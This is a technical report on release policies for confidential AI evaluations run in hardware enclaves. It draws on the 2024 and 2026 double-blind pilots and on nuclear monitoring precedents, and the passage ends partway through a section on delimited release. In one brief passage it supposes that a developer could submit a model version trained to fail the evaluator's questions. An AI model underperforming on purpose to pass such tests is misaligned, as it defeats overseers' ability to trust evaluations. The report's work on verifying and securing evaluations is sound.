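# Declassification policies and jointly signed release of confidential AI evaluation results

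## Enclaves, secret inputs and the decision about what may leave

In a confidential AI evaluation, a sealed computer runs an AI model on test questions, with the model kept secret from the evaluator and the questions kept secret from the model's owner. Some result must leave the computer for the test to be useful. In computer security, declassification means the deliberate, rule-bound release of something computed from secret data. Before a run, the parties agree on a release policy, which specifies which outputs may leave the computer, in what form, when and to whom. If both parties also sign the result with cryptographic keys, an outsider can check that both approved it.

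The theory of controlled release goes back to the early 1980s, but practical experience with it is recent and limited. A few companies, nonprofits and government institutes on good terms with one another ran pilots in 2024 and 2026. Rival states, for whom the arrangement would matter most, have not yet tried it in any published exercise.

### Why both sides hide something

The model owner's main secret is the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who holds a copy can run the model or alter it. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that developers guard the weights of leading models because of the money invested in them, the intellectual property, and capabilities that could be used for harm. They know of no outside evaluator who has received such weights in readable form to keep a benchmark secret.

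The evaluator needs to keep the test questions secret. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare a model that has already seen the questions to a student who has peeked at the exam paper, whose perfect score then means nothing. Researchers call this contamination, and it is common. The *Double Blind Evals* report cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. An evaluator who tests through the developer's ordinary online interface reveals every question in plain text and must then rely on a promise not to reuse it. Benchmark makers therefore keep some questions private. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, that safety benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts per language and another 12,000 private prompts for the official test. Some questions are also dangerous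 to reveal. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, give the example of a test containing secret information about bioweapons, which the model owner should not see.

A third party that both sides trust would solve the problem. The US standards agency NIST offers something close to this: it tests voluntarily submitted models on unseen data in its own closed-off environment. This works for developers who trust NIST. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) doubt that it would work for states, because an inspector that all the major powers trust is extremely difficult to find or create. They propose using hardware instead of an inspector, and foresee that it could be used, among other things, to run evaluations that produce verifiable results without exposing the details of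 the model.

### What a sealed computer can prove

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a computing environment isolated by hardware so that its operator cannot read its memory. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Attestable Audits* as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so a cloud company that inspects its own memory chips finds only scrambled data. The processor creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops.

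Keeping secrets from the operator is of little use to a party that does not know which program in the enclave will receive them. An attestation identifies that program, using a hash and a digital signature. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct two files that share one. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The hash of the software loaded into an enclave is called its measurement. The attestation is a report, signed with the hardware maker's keys, that gives the enclave's measurement.

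Before sending anything secret, each party separately checks the enclave's report. It sends the enclave a random number, which must reappear in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. It also checks that the signature leads back to the hardware maker and that the measurement matches the one it expects. The report contains a public key that the enclave generated when it started. The party encrypts its secret with this key so that only the enclave, which holds the matching private key, can decrypt it.

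To check an enclave's measurement, a party needs to know what value to expect. FOSDEM's *Reproducible builds for confidential computing* points out that the expected values often come from a third party, with no way to audit where that party got them. Without a reproducible build, a party can see that the enclave is running some fixed software, but not which software. A reproducible build lets anyone turn the same source code into a bit-for-bit identical program, which has the same measurement. One honest person can then expose a substitution by rebuilding the program and publishing the mismatch. Everybody still has to trust the chip maker for the processor's own firmware, because it is closed.

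None of this stops a party from changing its secret files, so the parties use commitments. A commitment is a short value, published in advance, that ties a party to one version of a file without revealing it. The usual method is to hash the file together with a long random string, because anyone who guessed the contents could check the guess against a hash of the file alone. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) applies the idea to a provider that commits to a model and then proves that each response came from that model and not a cheaper substitute. In an evaluation, the evaluator must also commit to its questions, since it could otherwise swap in harder ones afterward.

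Schnabl and colleagues built a working prototype from most of these pieces. They loaded a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, into an enclave on Amazon's cloud and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. In their protocol, the audit code produces a single aggregated result, and the attestation ties that result to the hashes of the model, the audit code and the data. The enclave had no access to GPUs, so inference cost about 22 times as much as on a GPU and ran about a hundred times slower. The design also requires trust in the hardware vendor, and researchers have repeatedly found attacks on enclaves of several makes. Other designs have two machines check each other instead of sharing one enclave.

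### What sealing leaves open

Even if all of this works perfectly, attestation proves which program ran, not whether that program keeps secrets. The enclave could run a program that prints the evaluator's questions on the model owner's screen, and the attestation would still be genuine.

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes input privacy from output privacy. Input privacy means that those who process information cannot see it, as when a postman carries a sealed envelope. Output privacy means that the recipient cannot use what arrives to work out things the sender meant to keep private. The envelope cannot ensure this, because it depends on what the sender wrote in the letter. The paper's example of good output privacy is a bomb-sniffing dog, whose handler learns that a bag is safe and nothing else about its contents.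 An enclave supplies input privacy, but output privacy depends on the program and the rule it follows.

Even a very short output reveals something about the secret inputs. In a standard puzzle, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. An enclave can compare the balances and answer in one word, but if the millionaire with five million learns that he is richer, he also learns that the other has less than five million.

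The strictest conceivable rule would forbid all such inferences. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called it noninterference and defined it for a machine with several users. Take any history of commands, strike out every command that a certain group of users issued, and run the machine on the remainder. The group does not interfere with another user if that user sees the same output in both cases, whatever the history. For a program that computes on secret data, the corresponding condition is that the visible output stays the same whichever value the secret takes:

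out(p, s) = out(p, s′) for every public input p and all secrets s and s′.

An evaluation that satisfied this condition would be worthless, because the evaluator would see the same output for a dangerous model as for a harmless one. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, make the general point that some systems must leak information in order to function. A statistics office that publishes an average salary reveals something about the individual salaries, and a login screen that rejects a password reveals that the guess was wrong. The security question for such systems is whether an attacker can get more information out of them than the designers intended.

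There is a precise way to say "this much and no more". Assume that the observer already knows the fact that the policy releases, and require that the system teach him nothing further. If a program may reveal whether a secret number is odd or even, then any two even numbers must produce identical observations, and so must any two odd ones. For an evaluation that releases only a grade, write M for the model and Q for the questions. The evaluator knows Q, so its side of the condition is:

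if grade(M, Q) = grade(M′, Q), then the evaluator sees exactly the same thing whether the model was M or M′.

The same condition applies to the model owner, with M fixed and Q varying. "Sees" covers everything a party can observe. If stronger models finish sooner and the evaluator can time the run, the condition fails even though the grade is correct.

The condition does not prevent every leak. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may log at most four digits of a customer's credit card number. If the rule does not specify who chooses the digits, an attacker can request different ones at each purchase and collect the whole number. An evaluation has the same weakness wherever one party can adjust its input between rounds, because each new grade can reveal something new about the other party's secret. Goguen and Meseguer had explicitly excluded this kind of inference, from authorised information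 to unauthorised, from their theory.

### The trial of 2024

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran the earlier of the two exercises with staff from the UK government's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) and the AI company Anthropic. The exercise used public stand-ins for both secrets. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, replaced an Anthropic model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a collection of biology questions and answers, replaced a confidential government test.

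*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a set-up in which each organisation ran its own server cluster. The enclave was a container on Microsoft's Azure cloud that combined AMD's memory protection, SEV-SNP, with an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip for AI. A researcher first wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of the model and the data, which had the right format but invented contents. The researcher then submitted the code with explicit policies on inputs, outputs and running conditions. Both organisations reviewed and approved the package and signed the code before the real files were sent to the enclave over an encrypted channel. The results went only to the researcher who had started the run, and the enclave then shut down and erased what remained.

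The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people spent about 96 per cent of the time preparing and agreeing. (Beers and Toner give a much looser figure for the run, "under two hours".) The proportion would change with a large model and thousands of questions, but reaching agreement would hardly be quicker with real secrets.

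The 2024 test kept less secret than a serious evaluation would need to. Anthropic could read UK AISI's evaluation code, and the outside researcher could see the model's full architecture. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the test used only public assets and so did not reach the central milestone of protecting two organisations' actual secrets.

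### The pilots of 2026

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced tests of its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite against prompts that Google could not see. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, went first, using prompts from the AILuminate reserve, which no model had ever processed. These prompts covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) then used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

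The enclave ran on Google's own cloud, in a product called Confidential Space. It combined an Intel processor with TDX, Intel's form of memory protection, and a single NVIDIA H100 in its confidential mode. OpenMined's PySyft software managed the approvals, for which the *Double Blind Evals* report sets out seven steps:

1. The model owner assembles the weights and the code that runs the model, the evaluator assembles the test and its code, and they confirm that they want to proceed.
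2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it. This party's only privilege is the power to switch the enclave off.
3. Each party requests the signed hash of the enclave's software.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions.
5. Each uploads its secret files and its code, with sensitive passages blacked out if it wishes.
6. Each reviews the other's code. For the blacked-out passages, a tool certifies that they call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. Each party then approves.
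7. Once both approvals are in, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one party or both, as they chose at submission.

A diagram in the report shows "aggregate metrics" going to the evaluator, but according to the account of the AVERI test, AVERI received the full text of the model's responses, which it decrypted and its staff judged. OpenMined says that Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses. A company on good terms with its evaluator can accept the evaluator reading the responses, particularly if they come from a small model that any customer can query, but the owner of a secret model may want to keep its responses confidential.

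Trask, Messing and colleagues admit three gaps. First, rebuilding Gemini from open-source components alone would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of the model's code or hold it to the agreed list of functions. Second, the guest operating system inside the enclave has open source code and published reference values, but outsiders cannot reproduce the individual builds because the build process requires private signing keys. Third, Google's own service signed and verified the attestation in the pilot. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* describes a verifier as an external system that checks an enclave's evidence against a policy, and notes that users may build their own. According to Google Cloud's documentation, Google's attestation service maintains its own reference values and its own rules for judging them.

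Each gap is tolerable alone, but together they weaken the guarantee more than the list suggests. An enclave's protection depends on the cloud operator and the chip maker not colluding against the user. Here Google was the cloud operator, but it also owned the model, wrote the code that no outsider could fully read, and acted as the verifier. AVERI's prompts were safe as long as Google behaved well, which AVERI had good reason to expect but an evaluator from a hostile state would not.

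These pilots involved companies rather than rival states. They showed that two organisations with real secrets can complete the procedure, and that legal agreement and code review are the slow part. They barely addressed the release of results. In both years the parties jointly approved the code that would run, but neither write-up describes a result that both parties signed or a limit on what a series of results may reveal, and the 2026 report contains no scores.

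### An example to follow

An invented case will help work through these missing parts in detail. Party A owns a secret model. Party B has 400 secret questions, each of which the model either passes or fails. They do not trust each other, and neither will accept the other's word about the outcome. Up to 12 times a year, they run the evaluation inside an enclave. Each run, called a round, releases either "no result" or one of four grades, for 0–24, 25–49, 50–74 or 75–100 per cent of questions passed.

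If percentages round down, the grades correspond to 0–99, 100–199, 200–299 and 300–400 passes. From outside the enclave, a model that passes 201 questions must look the same as one that passes 299, but a 300th pass changes the grade. Party B gets far less information than AVERI did, because it doesn't see the responses or learn the exact score or which questions the model failed. Its staff therefore can't mark the answers, so a program inside the enclave has to do it, and both parties have to agree in advance to accept the program's results.

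States have faced a similar problem with measurements from nuclear monitoring, and their release rules are the nearest precedent. Using these rules as a guide, A and B have to write their own policy, including an output schema, which is the exact list of fields a result may contain and the values each may take. They have to work out how much a grade reveals and set a leakage budget for all rounds combined. Someone has to write the release code, the small program through which every output must pass, and convince the other side that it follows the policy. The parties must agree on the exact bytes they will sign, when they will approve them, and how to produce a signature that neither can make alone. They need a public record that neither can edit unnoticed, so that a third state or a journalist can check a result and know how far to trust it. Since the arrangement is meant to last for years,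 they also need rules for what happens when a key leaks, a grade turns out to be wrong, or one of them wants to change the policy.

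## Release rules states already use for nuclear monitoring data

States that distrust each other have shared nuclear monitoring data for decades, under release rules they negotiated in advance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) collects detailed data and keeps most of it confidential. The network built for the nuclear test-ban treaty sends its data to every participating state. Equipment for checking nuclear warheads exists only as prototypes. It takes a secret measurement and shows the inspector a coloured light.

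### IAEA safeguards

The IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. States report their stocks, and inspectors measure them. Most states without nuclear weapons have accepted these checks, called safeguards, in agreements that follow the model text INFCIRC/153.

Under paragraph 5 of the model text, the agency may not publish what it learns through safeguards, or pass it to any state, organisation or person, except in two cases. It may give specific information to its Board of Governors, a body of 35 states, and to staff whose duties require it, but only as far as the agency's work requires. It may also publish summarised information about nuclear material if the Board so decides and the states directly concerned agree. Iran's agreement with the IAEA contains this clause in nearly the same words.

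Publication therefore needs the approval of both the Board and the state. The IAEA's older safeguards rules, reprinted in a 2026 collection of texts, gave states less control. The Board could publish summarised lists of safeguarded items on its own authority and needed the consent of the states concerned only to publish anything further.

The Additional Protocol of 1997, INFCIRC/540, gave inspectors more information and wider access. According to the IAEA, Board members wanted strict confidentiality rules for the new measures. Article 15 therefore obliges the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" for protecting secrets. The regime must include principles for handling confidential information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for breaches and alleged breaches. The Board approves and periodically reviews the regime. Article 15 adds no new category of publishable information.

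The IAEA gives larger audiences less detail. Inspectors and analysts work with the measurements. The Board receives reports on individual states and a yearly Safeguards Implementation Report. According to NTI's *IAEA Safeguards Reaching Safeguards Conclusions*, the agency has regularly published a Safeguards Statement for the public since 1979, with its overall conclusions and some technical information.

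Suspected violations follow a separate route under Article XII of the agency's Statute. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who sends the report to the Board. If the Board finds a violation, it calls on the state to correct it immediately and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. None of these steps requires the state's consent, although publishing even a harmless summary does. Otherwise, a state could hide a violation by refusing to have it published.

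When a state and inspectors need data from the same instrument, a signal splitter lets them share it. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes splitters as devices that share a detector's signal without degrading or changing it. The paper proposes them mainly to save money, since a plant could then also use an expensive detector for its own accounting. Splitters also reduce how much the parties must take on trust. Each party can record the signal with its own electronics, so if one later alters its record, the two copies will disagree. Both must still trust the detector and the splitter, so those parts need seals or joint inspection.

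### Leaks and the dispute with Iran

The confidentiality clause binds the agency but not the governments that receive its reports, which regularly reach the press.

Iran is the main case. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA Board of Governors voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined the bombing. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed facilities.

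On 13 November 2026 the IAEA sent its member states a confidential report on Iran, and journalists quoted from it within hours. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency admitted it did not know the Isfahan plant's exact location, its status, or whether it contained nuclear material. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it* (2026) quoted Iran's correspondence with the agency and gave the agency's figure for Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms at up to 60 per cent purity. The two articles gave far more detail than a yearly public statement would contain.

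According to the Associated Press, Iran had also written to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, asking the agency to ensure that nobody disclosed, misused or exploited such information. Two days after the leak, the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman blamed American and European pressure for repeated leaks to Western media before the official release, and called the flaw intentional. His remarks were reported by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, in *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), and are good evidence only of Iran's position. The press coverage confirms that the reports leak but does not show that the agency's management wants them to, because any official in a capital that receives a copy can show it to a journalist.

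A cryptographic release mechanism could not prevent this kind of leak either, because anyone who can read a result can repeat it. But a designer can control how much the leaked document contains. A leaked IAEA report contains stock figures and diplomatic letters, while a leaked grade from the example evaluation would be one of four words.

Iran's case also shows that release rules cannot make a state allow measurement. According to the Associated Press, inspectors should normally verify such highly enriched material every month, but they have been unable to verify Iran's since June 2025. The agency could still report that it had been unable to verify the material, and Iran could not block the report.

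### The nuclear test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits all nuclear explosions. States adopted it in New York on 10 September 1996, according to the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996). Its preamble calls for a ban that is "internationally and effectively verifiable", according to the official text from the CTBTO, the organisation that runs the monitoring network. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories worldwide. The stations detect shock waves in the ground, oceans and air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

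Article IV gives all member states equal access to the data, both raw and processed. Under the treaty, each state judges for itself whether an event was a nuclear explosion, and it needs the data to do so. A few powers have their own monitoring networks, and if only those powers could see the data, the other states would have to accept their accusations or denials. Sharing seismic data also gives away few secrets, because the waves cross borders whether or not a government wants them to, and a recording reveals little about the country where the station stands.

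The host country operates the stations on its territory, so a state that had tested a weapon would have the motive and the opportunity to falsify the data. To prevent this, each station digitally signs its data with a private key that stays in its equipment, then sends the data to the data centre in Vienna.

Encryption would also have protected the data, but the host could not then have seen what was leaving its territory and might have suspected espionage. If the station had used a checksum based on a secret key shared with the data centre, the data centre could have forged a record with the same key, and a third state could not have told who produced it. A signature avoids both problems. It proves what the station sent, but not that the sensor was recording natural conditions, because someone could tamper with the surrounding ground or the cable. The network therefore also relies on tamper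 detection and on stations in several countries usually recording the same large event.

The data is available to all member states but not to the general public. Governments receive it through their national data centres, scientists can apply for access under contract, and special arrangements cover tsunami warnings. The treaty also requires protection of confidential information about civil and military activities that comes to light during verification.

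On-site inspections need stronger protection, because inspectors may enter places that have nothing to do with testing. A member state can request an inspection, and at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve it. The inspection area can cover up to 1,000 square kilometres. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment there and restrict radiation measurements to the types and energies that matter for the inspection. It may also declare restricted-access sites of up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total. A state that limits access must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance by other means.

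The inspected state sees the draft report before other member states and has 48 hours to comment and to identify information that it considers irrelevant to the inspection and unsuitable for circulation. The Director-General must consider its proposed changes, adopt them wherever possible, and annex its comments to the report, which then goes to all member states. The inspected state can't block the report, and the short deadline keeps it from delaying circulation by arguing.

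This procedure has never been tested in a real dispute, because the treaty has not entered into force. Article XIV requires 44 named states to ratify it first. After Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, nine of them had no ratification in place: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The monitoring stations operate provisionally and send their data to the states that have signed, but no state can yet demand an on-site inspection.

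### Reducing a warhead measurement to a light

An inspector can confirm that a sealed container holds part of a nuclear weapon by measuring the radiation coming out of it, but the measurement also reveals how the weapon was designed. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to find a way for the agency to verify plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning how the weapons were designed. According to *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001), they considered every available method and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

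Their answer was to compare the measurement with agreed thresholds inside a closed system and to release only the outcome. Such a system is called an information barrier, and the property it tests is an attribute. Langner and colleagues list three attributes for plutonium. With m for the mass of plutonium and r for the ratio of the isotope plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, the system asks:

- is plutonium present?
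- is r < 0.1?
- is m above an agreed threshold?

The ratio matters because weapon plutonium contains little plutonium-240. The three answers give the inspector at most three bits of information. If the threshold is 2 kilograms, the inspector cannot distinguish a container with 2.1 kilograms from one with 5 kilograms.

The designers wanted the equipment to hold as little as possible that could leak. Under their specification, the software sat in memory that nobody could rewrite, secret measurements went only into memory that loses its contents without power, and the system had no hard drives. Simple switches were the only input. One-way barriers protected the few lines that carried data in or out, and shielding blocked stray electromagnetic signals. If anyone opened the system during a secret measurement, a separate "security watchdog" cut the power, which destroyed the data.

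The system also had an open mode, in which the inspector could see all the data from unclassified material. The measuring electronics had no connection to the security devices except for power, so they could not detect which mode was in use. Seeing them work correctly in open mode therefore gave the inspector some reason to trust the lights in secure mode.

This secrecy made faults hard to find. In two American prototypes, according to Langner and colleagues, intermittent problems appeared in secure mode and vanished in open mode, where diagnostic information was available. The engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. They suggested giving the host private access to error codes through a one-way barrier, to assure the inspector that the host was not tampering with the system. An AI evaluation that releases only a grade or "no result" will have the same difficulty, and an error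 message written to help a programmer could easily include a secret question.

The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002 without being put into practice, but Russian engineers finished a system of this type and demonstrated it in June 2009 at Sarov, a closed nuclear research centre. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues (2010) report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that the system used a mass threshold of 2 kilograms. A source with 3.5 kilograms of plutonium and a ratio of 0.07 produced three green lights. The other sources, including one of 1 kilogram with a ratio of 0.25, also produced the correct light patterns. When the operators opened a door during a secret measurement or switched off the power, the system shut down as designed.

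The American observers were not allowed into the room, so they sat in a conference room in an open area, followed the work by telephone and watched a video of it each afternoon. To check that the video was not an old recording, they handed over objects each morning that the Russians could not have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in the video. They also asked the operators to smile and wave at particular moments, and once chose which plutonium source to measure next. The baggage tag served the same purpose as the random number that a party sends to an enclave before accepting its attestation.

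The United Kingdom and Norway began similar work in 2007, the first time a state with nuclear weapons and one without had attempted it together. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a battery-powered box with a radiation detector. A green light meant the declared material was present, and a red light meant it was absent or there was too little of it. The box deleted all its data immediately after showing the result.

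The UK and Norway held a trial inspection in 2009 using invented countries. Norway played the nuclear-armed host, Torland, and the UK played the inspecting state, Luvania. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. Both teams documented the inspection and held the measurement data jointly until Torland officially released them. Torland also supplied the inspectors' notepads and reviewed every note. Luvania then wrote a report and Torland added its observations, much as the test-ban treaty provides.

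The box confirmed the material all four times, and both teams felt confident that they had met their obligations. But Norway and the United Kingdom warn that individually harmless information can become sensitive when combined. They suggest that a host might agree to requests only "in principle" until it has seen all of them. Party A and Party B cannot wait like this, because neither knows at the start of the year what inputs will be used in later rounds.

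### Why neither side trusted the other's electronics

A light is useful only if the inspector trusts that it is accurate. The host must also trust that the box does nothing except switch on the light. Arms-control engineers call the inspector's check authentication and the host's check certification.

Satisfying either the host or the inspector alone is fairly easy. If the host built the box, it could be sure that the box kept its secrets, but the inspector might suspect that the green light came on for any container. If the inspector built it, the host might suspect a hidden transmitter. Examining the box doesn't settle the matter, because whoever examines it last could change something, so both will want to go last. Under the Trilateral Initiative, the host country was to manufacture and certify the equipment, and Shea called authentication "the most challenging IAEA task".

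MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a procedure that avoids the fight over the last inspection:

1. Both parties design the system together.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the measurement, and one or more to take home.
4. The inspector examines the copies taken home in any way it likes, including taking them apart.
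5. Both parties test the copy chosen for the measurement.
6. They use it.

The host never has to leave the inspector alone with a machine that will later measure something secret, and the host cannot know which copies of the machine the inspector will dismantle.

How much protection this gives depends on the number of copies. Suppose the host delivers n copies and has tampered with k of them, and the inspector takes m copies home and always finds tampering in those. The host gets away with a false measurement if the chosen copy is a bad one and all the copies taken home are good:

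P = (k/n) × C(n−k, m) / C(n−1, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With ten copies, of which the inspector takes one home, the host does best by tampering with five and succeeds about 28 per cent of the time. If the inspector takes four home, the host's best chance falls to 11 per cent. That may deter a state that fears being caught, but it is weak compared with the guarantees that cryptographers expect. MacArthur and colleagues themselves note that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive if carried to extremes.

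Examining a copy may also fail to reveal tampering. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that their improved box could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, though the engineers described it as a research tool that would be challenging to use in the field. To learn which kind of software is easier to authenticate, they wrote the same analysis twice, once in the high-level language Ada and once in assembly code, which is much closer to the processor's instructions.

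Digital chips remain the main obstacle. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, write that current inspection techniques cannot confirm that a chip with millions of tiny transistors contains no undeclared circuits. They built an information barrier without digital logic chips or software. It has about 500 ordinary components, each roughly a centimetre in size, which an inspector can X-ray or cut open. Only 15 of them carry the raw, potentially secret signal.

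The device fires neutrons at an object and counts those that arrive within agreed time windows. Slower neutrons arrive later, so each window corresponds to a range of energies. Different isotopes absorb neutrons of different energies. In tests, the device distinguished highly enriched uranium, which represented a real weapon part, from depleted uranium, which represented a fake. Even a few counts could reveal something about the object, so the host also places a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious component could still be substituted during manufacture or shipping, and that they have not dealt with the detector, the cables or the neutron source. No current treaty would use such a device. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 and had counted only deployed strategic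 warheads.

### What carries over to AI results

| | Recipient | Level of detail | Consent | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Agency staff and the Board; the public gets a summary | Full measurements inside the agency, mostly conclusions outside | The Board and the states concerned must approve publication; a finding of non-compliance needs only the Board | Staff rules, breach procedures and Board votes |
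| Test-ban treaty | All member states | Raw and processed station data; inspection reports after review | States consent in general by joining; an inspected state may comment but not block | Signatures and overlapping stations; the member states and the UN deal with violations |
| Warhead information barriers | The inspectors | One to three yes/no answers | Both parties approve the design; the host may also control the release of data | Equipment that can show nothing else, with seals and inspections |

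The example evaluation most resembles the warhead barrier, because both reduce a secret number to a coarse answer. Joint design and the open mode both carry over directly. Before the first secret round, A and B can run the whole procedure on a public model with public questions and inspect everything. They can do better than the inspectors at Sarov, because the enclave's measurement shows whether the secret round is running exactly the same software, so they can compare hashes instead of selecting copies at random.

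The analog approach does not carry over to AI hardware, because the processor is still a chip that neither party can fully inspect, and nobody can run a large AI model on 500 hand-sized parts. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that rival blocs could design AI hardware jointly, or that each could build the protective enclosure for the chips that the other uses, so that both have a reason to build it well. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart expect that enclaves could soon let states test each other's models with code that both have approved, but they doubt that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. The analog approach may still have a modest use in limiting what leaves the system. Four grades and "no result" make five possible outputs, which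 fit into three bits, and a small circuit that both sides have inspected could block anything longer.

A and B can adopt the test-ban treaty's practice of signing data where they originate, so that neither the operator nor the recipient can alter them unnoticed. They cannot copy the treaty's openness with raw data, because the raw data of an AI evaluation are the secret questions and the model's responses. They also cannot cross-check results the way analysts compare a faulty seismic station's data with data from neighbouring stations, because no second instrument can measure how a secret model did on secret questions.

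Both the IAEA and the test-ban treaty (CTBT) limit what an inspected state can block. Iran could not stop the agency from reporting that it had been shut out, and a state inspected under the CTBT can attach its objections to the report but cannot stop its release. By contrast, either party can block a jointly signed release by not signing, and there is no equivalent of the IAEA's Board to overrule it. If A can see the grade before deciding whether to sign, only flattering grades will be released. The policy should therefore either bind both parties before the evaluation is run or make a refusal to sign visible to others.

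The warhead projects did not solve what Norway and the United Kingdom call the initialization problem, which A and B also face. The box could confirm that the material in the container matched the declaration, but not that the object was the declared weapon. Similarly, an enclave can prove that a particular file scored in the top grade, but not that A actually uses that model. Scher and Thiergart propose checking that the code and weights under evaluation match those in deployment or training. That requires access to A's other computers, which an agreement about one enclave does not provide. A model is also easier to disguise than a warhead. Plutonium emits the same radiation whether or not an inspector is present, but A could train a version of its model to fail B's kind of question and submit that version.

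## Writing the release policy: fields, grades and recipients

Party A and Party B should start from the decision that the result will inform, because any detail beyond what the decision requires reveals secrets without helping anyone make it. Suppose B's 400 questions test skill at breaking into computer networks, so a high score is a sign of danger, and the two sides have agreed on the consequence of each grade. Below 25 per cent, A may do as it likes with the model. From 25 per cent, it must warn B before training a stronger version. From 50 per cent, it must restrict who can use the model, and from 75 per cent it must withdraw the model until both sides agree on safeguards.

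This agreement needs four grades because it has four courses of action. A score of 57 per cent would lead to the same action as a score of 68, so B doesn't need the exact figure. If A and B cared only about the restriction at 50 per cent, two grades would be enough. Negotiators who haven't decided which actions depend on the score will tend to ask for more detail in case it proves useful, with no clear basis for limiting what they ask for.

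### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands sort published definitions of safe release by four questions: what information a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. The shop that logs four digits of a credit card number limited what it could release but not who chose the digits. Askarov and Sabelfeld argue in *Localized Delimited Release* that a system needs to combine defences that address different questions, or attackers will find a way around the one it has. The four questions therefore make a good checklist for anyone drafting a release policy.

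For A and B, the answer to "what" is one grade, but "who" is harder to answer. Sabelfeld and Sands discuss a requirement called robust declassification, under which someone who can manipulate the system must learn no more than someone who only watches it. An evaluation cannot fully meet this requirement, because B chooses the questions, and its choice affects what the grade reveals about A's model. B could submit 199 questions that every model passes, 200 that no model passes, and one real question. The total would be either 199 or 200, which fall on opposite sides of a cut between grades, so B would learn from the grade whether the model passed the real question. Similarly, A could submit a model trained to answer only questions about email servers and learn roughly how many of B's questions concern them.

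The policy can limit these tricks by restricting how often each side may change its file. The enclave could also first run B's questions on several public models and reject the file if nearly every question gets the same result from all of them. That would catch the crude version of B's trick, but probably not a careful one.

"Where" covers which parts of the program may release data and which classes of recipient may receive it. A and B allow data to leave only through the release code. A "when" rule can require that extracting the secret would take an attacker an infeasible amount of computing, that a leak is very improbable, or that some other event happens first, as when a seller hands over a software key only after payment. A and B mostly need the last kind of rule, so that the enclave releases a grade only after both sides have committed to their files and approved the round.

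### How a program can launder a secret

A policy that permits only an average or a grade can still fail if a program tampers with the numbers first. Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, illustrate this with a program that publishes the average of n secret salaries, h1 to hn:

```
avg := declassify((h1 + h2 + ... + hn) / n)
```

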